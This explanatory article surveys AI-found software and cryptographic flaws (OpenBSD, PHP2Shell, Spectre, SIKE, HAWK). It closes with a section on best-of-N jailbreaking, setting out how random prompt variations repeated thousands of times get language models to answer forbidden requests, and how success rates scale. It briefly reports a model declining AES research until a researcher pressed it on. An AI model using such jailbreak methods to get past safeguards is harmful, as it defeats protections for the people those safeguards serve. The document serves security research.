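About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the TCP bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the TCP bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Anyone looking for that particular bug would have had to pay for the whole search. If any of the findings would have been equally welcome, the cost was about $500 per finding, assuming there were 40.

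The runs did not all have the same chance of finding the TCP bug, since most of them concentrated on files that didn't contain it. An agent that started on the right file may have had a much better chance than the overall rate of 1 in 1,000, but one success is too little evidence to say how much better. The developers of another tool, open·kritt, measure a workflow's success rate directly by running it many times on a known bug, according to PentesterLab (2026), a security training company that reviews new research.

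The FFmpeg campaign took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in projects that OSS-Fuzz tests, with one run per entry point. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories, and it took complete control of the program on ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, reached the mildest category at most 175 times and the second mildest about 100 times, and it never took complete control. These projects had already been fuzzed at large scale, so the results show that a different kind of search could still find many flaws in them, though not what a fuzzer would have found for the same money.

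### The value of a crash

AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector, gave the agents a nearly perfect way to check whether a suspected memory bug was real. Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg when they published. They say they concentrated on memory bugs partly because these are easy to check.

Agents do much worse without such a check. Joseph Thacker and a colleague spent five months building an agent to find flaws in websites, where a typical bug lets one user see another's data and nothing crashes. PentesterLab's issue of 13 July 2026 reports that about 80% of the raw findings were false. Adding a second agent solely to disprove the first one's findings lowered that to about 60%. The project reported 126 vulnerabilities. Of these, 77 were accepted or still under review, 35 duplicated other reports, and the recipients closed the other 14 as informative or not applicable.

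A crash also doesn't show how serious a bug is. Anthropic had another agent screen out trivial findings, then paid security professionals to check reports before sending them on. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Both checking and repair are slow. When Anthropic published, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

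Later campaigns have had the same problem. In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits began working with OpenAI and open-source developers on a program to find and fix bugs. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, and warns that overstretched maintainers have to separate real vulnerabilities from false ones that sound plausible.

### Recognizing a bug or working it out

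A model that finds a bug by reading code may have reasoned its way to it or recalled it from training data. Carlini and colleagues note that the two can be hard to tell apart in tests on known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic partly avoided this problem by looking for bugs that nobody had reported, since a model can't have memorized those. The model could still have learned these types of bug, because programmers have confused markers with real values before and have often compared numbers in ways that fail when the numbers wrap around. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks language models suit the work because it depends on patterns, there is a huge public record of those patterns, and tools give quick feedback on each guess.

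Finding some vulnerabilities takes more than matching a familiar pattern to a few lines of code. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that OpenAI's o3 model found in 2025. One connection to a server can free an object in memory while another connection is still using it. Using memory after freeing it is a very old kind of mistake, but to find this one, the model had to work out how two simultaneous connections could share the object.

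### Weaker models that read every file

If a bug is easy to recognize once a model examines the right code, covering all the code may matter more than using the strongest model. Eddie Zhang tested this on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. The test used a vulnerability Zhang knew of that had no public description or fix, so the models could not recall it from their training data. PentesterLab summarizes the results.

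| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Semgrep, a scanner that uses written rules | Missed it |
| Strix, an autonomous AI agent, in one run | No find in nearly 12 hours, using 60 million tokens |
| Frontier models | Succeeded only some of the time |
| A model on local hardware, reading file by file | Succeeded every time, using 120 million tokens |

Almost every model spotted the flaw when it reviewed the relevant file. Agents that chose which files to review often didn't reach that file, or didn't examine it closely when they did. In the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of success was close to one on the right file and close to zero on the others, so reviewing every file worked better than making educated guesses about where to look.

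The sweep used twice as many tokens as Strix, so the two were not compared at equal effort. The sweep was practical because the model ran on Zhang's own hardware, where extra tokens required little more than electricity and time. At the rates Provos gives for commercial models, 120 million tokens would cost roughly $360 with Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet model and $1,800 with Opus.

The result is also based on one fairly minor bug. *CVE-2026-12194* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 2.3 out of 10. An attacker needs access to an interface that is off by default. A sweep would probably do less well on a bug like the one in Little CMS, where no single file shows the whole problem. But the same setup then found an unknown flaw in myVesta, a web hosting control panel, within eight hours. *OpenAnt* (2026) supports the general approach.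 It divides a program into small units for a model to analyze, then tries to confirm any suspected vulnerabilities. It found new ones in projects including OpenSSL and WordPress.

### Can cheaper models replace Mythos Preview?

Provos argues that the ability to find such bugs comes from the workflow around a model, not only from restricted models like Mythos Preview. In his system, one agent keeps a log and decides which specialist agent to use next, and the specialists read code, form hypotheses and test them. One investigation of a medium-sized program costs about $30 with Sonnet 4.6 or $150 with Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, used more tokens but cost about the same as Sonnet.

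Provos's replication of the OpenBSD bug is weaker evidence than it first appears. He pointed the system at code that he already knew contained the bug, which removed most of the searching that Anthropic had used a thousand runs to do. Sonnet identified the flaw from the source code but couldn't demonstrate it, so Provos switched to Opus and guided it manually to get a working demonstration.

His later results are more persuasive. After he improved the workflow, it found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, all of which had been publicly fuzzed for years. GLM 5.1 found one that was 18 years old. Provos withheld the names and details while developers prepared fixes, and he doesn't say how many investigations found nothing, so nobody can yet compare his cost per bug with Anthropic's.

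The gap between models looks wider when they have to turn a bug into a working attack. In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Provos turned to a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to judge the severity of the bug GLM had found. Cheap models therefore seem good enough to find many bugs, but stronger ones have a clear advantage in exploiting them. For defense, OpenAI similarly advises organizations to use cheaper models for broad coverage and the best ones for the hardest problems.

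A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for users who seem to be building attacks and make the model refuse to help them. Opus 4.7 refused to build a complete attack for Provos, who was trying to establish how urgent the flaw was. An attacker running GLM on private hardware would face no such monitoring and could use a version without refusals. Restrictions on the strongest models can still delay attackers, but they do little against bugs that a downloadable model can find.

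### Later models and the WordPress flaw

In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber published a serious flaw in WordPress, the website software, that it had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researcher Adam Kues asked the model for a way to take over a site without logging in. Cyber Security News reports that Kues had the model use up to four agents in parallel for at least six hours, and barred it from consulting the internet or the code's change history. The model first found a way for outsiders to insert commands into database queries. Further work extended this into control of the server.

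Someone might have stopped after the first suspicious behavior and reported a smaller problem. PentesterLab's issue of 20 July suggests that the main advantage of agents may be that they make it practical to keep investigating. Tenable's guide to the flaw (2026) quotes Kues as saying that no researcher could have found and completed the attack in ten hours without AI. That claim is hard to test. The bug affected only versions released since December 2025, so it had not survived decades of expert review as OpenBSD's had.

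After the flaw was announced on July 17, attackers needed very little of that effort. Working attack code appeared within hours, and Tenable reports that people attributed the speed to AI tools that compare a program before and after a fix. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes attackers using the flaw to install lasting backdoors on servers.

Newer models can also choose to fuzz. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber examined zlib, a widely used compression library, it concluded that reading such well-reviewed code again was unlikely to help, so it built fuzzing harnesses for about a dozen entry points in a day. PentesterLab estimates that this could replace weeks of specialist work. The model also judged one of the resulting crashes unlikely to happen in real use.

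### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in. The flaws affected every version from 5.4.0, which came out in 2012, to the latest release.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with using GPT-5.6 Sol to find one critical flaw, and says that Wiz, another security company, independently found both flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. But if two defenders found the same flaw separately, an attacker with similar tools might have found it too.

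A small group of PHP maintainers already knew about at least one of the bugs, according to Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The bug had stumped them, but researchers with AI turned it into working attacks in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The important discovery here was what an attacker could do with a known bug, which a developer who sees only a malfunction may not give much priority.

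TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that defenders had about two months to prepare in private before leaked details forced an early release of the patches. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the patches. The security company OffSeq recorded a suspicious request on its decoy servers about 16 hours before the patches. These dates don't show whether the attackers found the flaws themselves or learned about them from the leak.

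The attacks involved few attempts. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counted nine source addresses in 48 hours. The most active one sent 269 requests, including a two-minute sweep through different sizes, so even an attacker who knew the flaw had to search a little. OffSeq's decoys could record attempts but not be taken over, so these numbers don't measure the success rate. Limiting requests might slow such a sweep, but the fix removes the flaw. Until a site installed the fix, filters that block suspicious requests offered some protection, and OpenAI says companies including Cloudflare had helped prepare protections in advance.

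Early reports of mass activity described attempts more than successful break-ins. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported some successful attacks but no sign of them on a large scale. On October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers with links to China had compromised 24 firewalls, after attacks on targets in four countries. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the modest number of known victims, because that number may be partly a result of the emergency response.

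Two days after releasing the fixes, PHP's developers warned of another flaw that could let attackers run code, though The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) notes that it required an unusual configuration. Calif's list of its published finds, *$ cat bugs.txt*, already included a 21-year-old PHP vulnerability from May. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP, so attackers could still exploit flaws that defenders had already fixed.

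## Spectre, SIKE and HAWK: flaws that waited for an idea

The bugs in FFmpeg, OpenBSD and PHP were mistakes in particular programs that developers could patch. Spectre and the flaws in SIKE and HAWK were in the designs themselves, so they affected every chip or program that followed those designs correctly. Spectre affects fast processors, while SIKE and HAWK were cryptographic schemes that experts had examined for years as possible United States standards. In all three cases, most of what an attacker needed was already public, but nobody had put it together.

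### How a processor's discarded guesses reveal secrets

A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. When it reaches a decision that depends on such a value, it guesses the outcome based on earlier ones and keeps going, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work and goes back. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls speculative execution the most important optimization in the processors that use it, which include essentially every modern high-performance chip.

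The discarded work leaves a trace. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 public numbers, with a secret elsewhere in its memory, and checks that any position a user asks for is between 1 and 16. An attack then goes like this:

1. The attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker asks for position 5,000, which holds one byte of the secret.
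3. While the processor waits for the length of the list, it assumes that the check will pass. It reads the secret byte, say 83, and the program's next instruction uses that byte to load entry 83 of a second table.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its results. But entry 83 stays in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data.
5. The attacker measures how long each of the table's 256 entries takes to load. Entry 83 loads fastest, so the secret byte is 83.

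Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2018) repeated such steps in *Spectre Attacks* to read the entire memory of a test program they had written. They also mounted the attack from JavaScript, the language web pages run in a visitor's browser. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defenses, describes a family of such attacks, which differ in what the processor predicts wrongly.

Intel's Pentium Pro executed instructions speculatively in 1995, so the Spectre weakness was about two decades old when Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported it to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Paul Kocher, working with several academic researchers, found it independently around the same time. It became public in January 2018.

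Processor designers already understood speculative execution, and Kocher had shown in 1996 that the time a computation takes can reveal a secret key. By the mid-2000s researchers were timing caches to steal keys. Someone still had to ask what a discarded guess leaves in the cache. Nobody had a reason to ask during ordinary testing, because the program's answers were all correct. A fuzzer could have triggered the leak millions of times without receiving a success signal.

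### Testing processors automatically

Once researchers knew what to measure, they could search for more leaks, and some did so by hand. *Speculative Buffer Overflows*, which appeared six months after the disclosure, showed that a discarded guess can also write past the end of a buffer, as the picture viewer did with its oversized image. The paper counts this as a minor variant of the original attack. *Automatic Detection of Speculative Execution Combinations* (2022) cites further variants that abuse predictions about where a function will return, and several tools that look for leaks automatically.

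*Revizor* (2021) applied the search to the processor itself. The tester writes a "contract", a precise statement of what a program is allowed to reveal through the cache. Revizor then generates short random programs and runs each on many inputs. According to the contract, some of those inputs should look identical to someone watching the cache. If they look different on the real chip, the processor has leaked something it shouldn't. That difference is the success signal that earlier testers lacked, and the tester doesn't need to know how the chip works inside.

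On Intel processors, Revizor found Spectre, two other known types of leak and several new variants, without false alarms. Microsoft researchers later extended the method to the boundaries between programs, operating systems and virtual machines. AMD identified a new group of leaks while investigating the researchers' report, and published fixes in July 2025.

Spectre began as an insight-heavy discovery and became a search-heavy one within about three years, but the search still depends on the original idea. A tool that monitors the cache won't detect a leak through another channel, such as power consumption, until someone thinks to measure it.

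Spectre has proved hard to remove. Programmers can insert barriers that make the processor wait at risky checks, but each barrier gives up some of the speed gained from speculation. Browser makers also made the clocks available to web pages less precise. This slows the attack by forcing the attacker to take more measurements, but it doesn't close the leak.

### What a longer key buys

Cryptographers usually express the strength of a scheme as a number of bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all, while adding little work for the defender. A machine that tests a trillion keys per second would try every 40-bit key in about a second, but would need about 10^19 years to try every 128-bit key.

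But the attacker has to search only if they have no better method. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! (about 4 × 10^26) possible keys, roughly as many as a cipher with an 88-bit key, and the same machine would need about 13 million years to try them all. Anyone who knows that E is the most common letter in English can break it by hand by counting the letters in a page of encrypted text. An alphabet with more symbols would allow far more keys, but the counting would take no longer.

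Public-key schemes, where one key is public and the other secret, are more exposed to this than symmetric ciphers, where both sides share one secret key. Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that designers make symmetric ciphers deliberately messy, so there is little structure to exploit. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem that is hard for everyone except the holder of the secret, and people have found only a handful of these. Green thinks too few people have studied even the older ones for anyone to be certain that no good attack remains to be found.

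### SIKE

SIKE was a public-key scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It let two computers agree on a secret over a public network. Its security depended on keeping an isogeny secret, which is a special kind of map from one elliptic curve to another. An eavesdropper could see both curves but not the map between them. But for the scheme to work, each side also had to publish where its secret map sent certain points.

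Those points had been part of the underlying method since 2011. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 to turn the points into a test for guesses about the secret. They could then guess and check the secret one digit at a time. In the smallest version of SIKE, one side's secret had 137 digits in base 3, or more than 10^65 possibilities. Each digit has only three possible values, so roughly a few hundred tests are enough.

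Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the attack broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in under an hour, and the three larger ones in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. It also solved a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000 in less than five minutes. The attack ran on a single core of an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, a server processor from 2013, according to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*.

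Longer keys barely helped against the new attack. SIKE's designers meant the smallest version to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher and the largest to match a 256-bit one, which is harder by a factor of 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. In practice, the largest version was only about 20 times harder to break than the smallest. If that trend continued, keys would have to be tens of thousands of times longer to restore even the smallest version's intended strength. Limiting the number of attempts would not have helped either, because the attacker needs only the public key and can run the attack on their own computer.

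Days after the paper appeared, NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* described how to rebuild the attack in free software. A second team published *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which in favorable cases replaces the digit-by-digit tests with a single computation. The second team's discovery wasn't clearly independent, because one of its members, Luciano Maino, had worked with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas.

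### HAWK and the missing symmetry

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. It was also meant to withstand quantum computers. It used lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a set of short arrows that generates such a grid. The public key gives the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, but not the arrows themselves. Anyone who finds a set of arrows that fits the public key can forge signatures.

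The best known attack was a general search for short arrows, and its cost rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. In May 2025 van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew an additional symmetry of the grid could at least halve the dimension of the problem, which would halve the security measured in bits. They had no such symmetry to offer and concluded that HAWK was unaffected. (Pulles was one of HAWK's designers.)

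The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was running a public competition for new signature schemes. HAWK advanced to the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). In its report on that evaluation, NIST asked for more work on exactly this problem, but noted that earlier techniques didn't seem to apply to HAWK.

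Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a usable symmetry. HAWK's arrows are built from powers of a number called ζ. Previous attacks of this type had all relied on the symmetry that replaces ζ with 1/ζ, while the new attack replaces ζ with −ζ. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis explain how this lets an attacker use only the public key to compute a second grid with half as many dimensions. The attacker can recover the secret key from one of the shortest arrows in that grid.

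The new attack saves work by searching for those arrows in fewer dimensions. By a common rule of thumb, finding a shortest arrow in *d* dimensions takes about 2^(0.292*d*) steps. HAWK's designers expected an attacker on HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use, to work in 452 dimensions, which would take about 2^132 steps. The new attack needs only 257 dimensions, or about 2^75 steps. These figures are for a single search, and an attacker has to repeat it many times, so the totals are higher.

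| Version | Designers' estimate of total cost | Proven upper limit with the new attack | Heuristic estimate with the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^147 |

Anthropic's summary that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half fits the last column better than the middle one. The heuristic figures are the fairer comparison, because the designers' estimates were also heuristic. Either way, the attack is still exponential, unlike the one on SIKE. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512, but they recovered two keys for HAWK-256, a weakened version published as a challenge, each in a few hours on one 96-core server.

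Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength, but HAWK appealed mainly because it was compact and fast. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its designers.

### What $100,000 bought

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of model usage at Anthropic's prices. Several agents worked in parallel, with access to published research and mathematical software. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible. A second found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was sound.

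The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, the human input was mostly project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. Straznickas and Weis likewise say they mainly directed, organized and verified the work. People also chose the target, and HAWK's designers reviewed the result before publication.

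Anthropic's other main result of that week, on AES, shows more clearly what supervision can add. AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher, and it scrambles data in ten or more rounds. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds, and Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks. At first the model wouldn't try, on the grounds that nothing easy was left to find. The researcher told it to look for new ideas, and later had to stop it from settling for simple attacks or switching to another cipher. None of these messages contained any cryptography. Mythos Preview eventually made the main computation in an attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, although the attack remains wholly impractical.

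So the researchers chose the problem and persisted with it, and the model worked out the mathematics. This is good evidence that computing can produce some insights, but HAWK was a favorable case in two respects.

First, much of the idea already existed. Van Gent and Pulles had described the kind of object that would weaken HAWK and how to use it, and Léo Ducas, another HAWK designer, had published the algorithm for finding the short arrows. The model had to find the missing symmetry and connect it to these results. Green observes that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Finding it was more like being told that some property of the squares settles the checkerboard puzzle, then working out which one, than like inventing the color argument. Still, experts had the same hint for a year and didn't find the symmetry.

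Second, the agents had an excellent success signal for HAWK. They could test the attack on miniature keys, which took seconds or minutes to recover, and check whether a recovered key could sign messages. The AES attack couldn't be tested this way because it is too large for anyone to run. Mythos Preview developed it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

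A rival attack shows that an idea can mislead before anyone can test it. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a method that would have broken HAWK far more thoroughly, provided that four plausible assumptions held. Within days, discussions with two other cryptographers exposed a counting mistake, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the method was much slower than they had thought.

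The $100,000 is the cost of a successful attempt, as was the figure for the run that found the OpenBSD bug. Anthropic reports only small improvements against several other well-known designs, including the hash function SHA-1. Nobody can calculate a success rate without a full list of the schemes its models attacked and the money spent on each.

Still, Anthropic's attack on HAWK was not just a lucky one-off. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Hengyi Luo had used a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, to find a second attack by another mathematical route. Luo's attack was weaker, needing 385 dimensions for HAWK-512 where Anthropic's needs 257. The same article warns that the greater danger lies in obscure ciphers that few experts have examined, such as those in industrial equipment. If an expert-level review costs $100,000, defenders can no longer assume that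 a cipher is too unimportant to attract one.

### Longer keys, paired schemes and quick replacement

In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main American standards for encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make these schemes efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by 21 cryptographers, found no present danger. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are infeasible.

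The result matters because of how the cost grows. With an ordinary exponential attack, doubling the size *n* of each structured component doubles the number of bits of security. The new algorithm takes about *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps for some constant *c*, if the number of components stays the same. The bits of security then grow with the square of log *n*. Going from *n* = 256 to *n* = 512 raises that square from 64 to 81, a gain of 27% where designers would have expected 100%. (ML-KEM and ML-DSA actually become stronger by adding components, with *n* fixed at 256, so this weakness doesn't affect them directly.)

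Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical attack and failed, but The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that the company is now less confident that structured lattices will remain secure. CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice.

Its advice separates the two kinds of risk fairly well. Choosing the highest security level an application can support gives a margin against faster searches and modest mathematical improvements, such as the one against HAWK, but it would not have protected SIKE. It also makes keys larger and computation slower.

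CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, as a defense against ideas like Castryck and Decru's. In hybrid encryption, two computers agree on one secret with each scheme and mix both secrets into the final key, so an eavesdropper has to break both schemes. Suppose each scheme has a 5% chance of being broken by an unforeseen idea within 20 years. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both are broken is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both schemes rest on the same mathematical problem, that chance could be close to 5%.

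For example, when Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they paired it with X25519, an established scheme that depends on a different mathematical problem. Anyone who recorded that traffic can now break the SIKE part in about an hour on one processor core, but still can't read the messages without also breaking X25519.

This kind of hybrid adds less than 3% to the size of the public key, because an X25519 key takes 32 bytes and one for the middle version of ML-KEM takes 1,184. But a large quantum computer would break X25519, leaving ML-KEM as the only protection. Combining two schemes that both resist quantum computers takes more data. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) notes that NIST has chosen a backup for ML-KEM called HQC, which is built on different mathematics. The smallest version of HQC sends roughly 6,700 bytes per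 exchange, compared with about 1,600 for ML-KEM, so using both would take about five times as much data as ML-KEM alone.

The independence assumed in that calculation may also be weaker than it looks. In the same month as the HAWK attack, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen announced AI-assisted breaks of challenge keys for McEliece, a scheme from the same broad family as HQC. Those keys were not in use, but if one model can study every family of schemes at once, a single advance in AI could expose flaws in both schemes of a pair.

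CIRG also recommends building systems in which an owner can replace a broken scheme quickly. The technical change may be small, but the organization first has to know where it uses the scheme, and every device must be able to accept an update. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* estimates that most organizations would need years, and that some equipment already in the field can never be changed. It recommends doing this work during the current move to quantum-resistant schemes, because organizations that wait will have to go through the same systems twice.

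Replacing a broken scheme quickly protects signatures better than secrets. Once everyone stops accepting a broken signature scheme, new forgeries are useless. But if an encryption scheme is broken, an eavesdropper can still read messages stored before the sender switched to something stronger, so data that must stay secret for decades needs the second scheme from the start.

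## Repeated jailbreak attempts and limits on them

An attacker can work on a cipher in private, but a company that runs a language model on its own servers sees every jailbreak attempt and can slow the attempts down or close the attacker's account. These limits matter most against best-of-N jailbreaking, which relies on many attempts.

The attacker makes small random changes to a forbidden request, sends it, and repeats with new changes until one attempt works or N attempts have failed. Much like blind fuzzing, this requires no knowledge of the model and no new idea. It can work because language models choose their words with some randomness, so a model that nearly always refuses a request may still answer it occasionally.

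*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on 159 forbidden requests. Its results are now dated because they describe models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The attack raised this to 41% with up to 100 varied attempts per request, and to 78% with 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on half of the requests with up to 100 attempts, which cost $9 to run, and on 89% with 10,000.

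Many of these successes depended on luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Adding an idea to the search made it much shorter. Combining random changes with another published jailbreak technique cut the attempts needed to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74% of requests from about 6,000 to 274. A cap of 1,000 attempts would have hindered the attack that used only random changes, but not the combined one.

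### Easy requests and hard ones

After 100 attempts per request, 59% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still unbroken, and after 10,000 attempts, 22% were. If all the requests had been equally hard, the 59% figure would imply a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and practically no request would have survived 10,000 attempts. More survived because the easy requests broke early, leaving the hard ones for the later attempts.

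Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success, *p*. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β).

Beta(1, 99), for example, has a mean of 0.01. About 63% of requests are harder than that, and a few are much easier. The curve's height at *p* is 99(1 − *p*)^98, and a request survives N attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^N. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of *p* gives the share of requests still unbroken:

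∫₀¹ 99(1 − *p*)^(98 + N) d*p* = 99 / (99 + N).

The table compares this with a set of requests that all have *p* = 0.01.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken if all requests are equally hard | Unbroken with Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1% |

The two cases are hard to distinguish in a test that stops at ten attempts. They diverge later because repeated failure is evidence that a request is hard to jailbreak. Under a Beta(1, 99) distribution, a request that has failed 900 times has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding on the next attempt, down from an average of 1% at the start.

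If all requests were equally hard to jailbreak, a cap of 1,000 attempts would protect almost nothing. With mixed difficulty, it still protects the hardest 9%, although half of the requests succeed within the first 100 attempts. The cap's value therefore depends on which requests are hardest, and developers try to make those the most dangerous ones, with some success. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to develop, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

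For any Beta distribution, the unbroken share after many attempts is close to a power law,

C N^(−α),

where *C* is a constant. With α = 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. With α = 0.5 they leave about a third.

Feng and colleagues checked the model with three attack methods, two language models and two automatic judges (programs that decide whether an answer counts as a success). They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for identical attempts, was off by 12 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, even though each attempt might have a one in 500 chance of success.

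The best attack also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes did worse on a single attempt than a language model trained to write jailbreaks, but they were ahead by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, by one judge's count, random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of single attempts a defense stops does not predict how well it withstands repeated ones. It also found that the factors that cause a defense to fail differ between having the model check requests itself and using a separate classifier.

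### Does the curve follow a power law?

Hughes and colleagues had fitted a power law to their results without a theory to explain it, and the Beta model supplied one. In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli argues that there is no clean power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of each request's chance of success follows a bell curve, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution does. As a result, the power law's exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate.

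In Biroli's experiments, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 by some point between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off. The early rise alone is consistent with the Beta model. With Beta(1, 99), for example, the exponent at N attempts is N/(99 + N), which starts near zero and reaches 0.5 at 99 attempts. But it then levels off toward 1, unlike the exponent in Biroli's experiments.

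The longer-range predictions are better evidence. Biroli fitted both models to runs of up to 100 attempts per request on two small language models, then compared their predictions with real runs of up to 10,000 attempts. The predictions from Biroli's own model for the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on the other.

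Biroli also offers an explanation for a finding that Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported earlier in 2026, that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential decline. In a test with a few hundred requests, once nearly all of them have been broken, the curve for the whole set is just the curve for the hardest request. If each attempt on that request has the same chance of success, the probability that it remains unbroken declines exponentially with the number of attempts. When Biroli used more requests, the switch came later, as expected if the size of the test set caused it.

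These experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Most of them also added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. A smaller test that changed the text instead followed the same pattern. Hughes and colleagues' data lend Biroli some support, because their power-law forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which attacks ended up succeeding most often.

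A company deciding whether to cap attempts at 50 or 200 can mostly ignore this dispute, because on one of Biroli's two models the rival curves were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The dispute matters more for predicting what someone with 10,000 attempts could do. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a small test will eventually overstate how many requests survive.

### Judging thousands of answers

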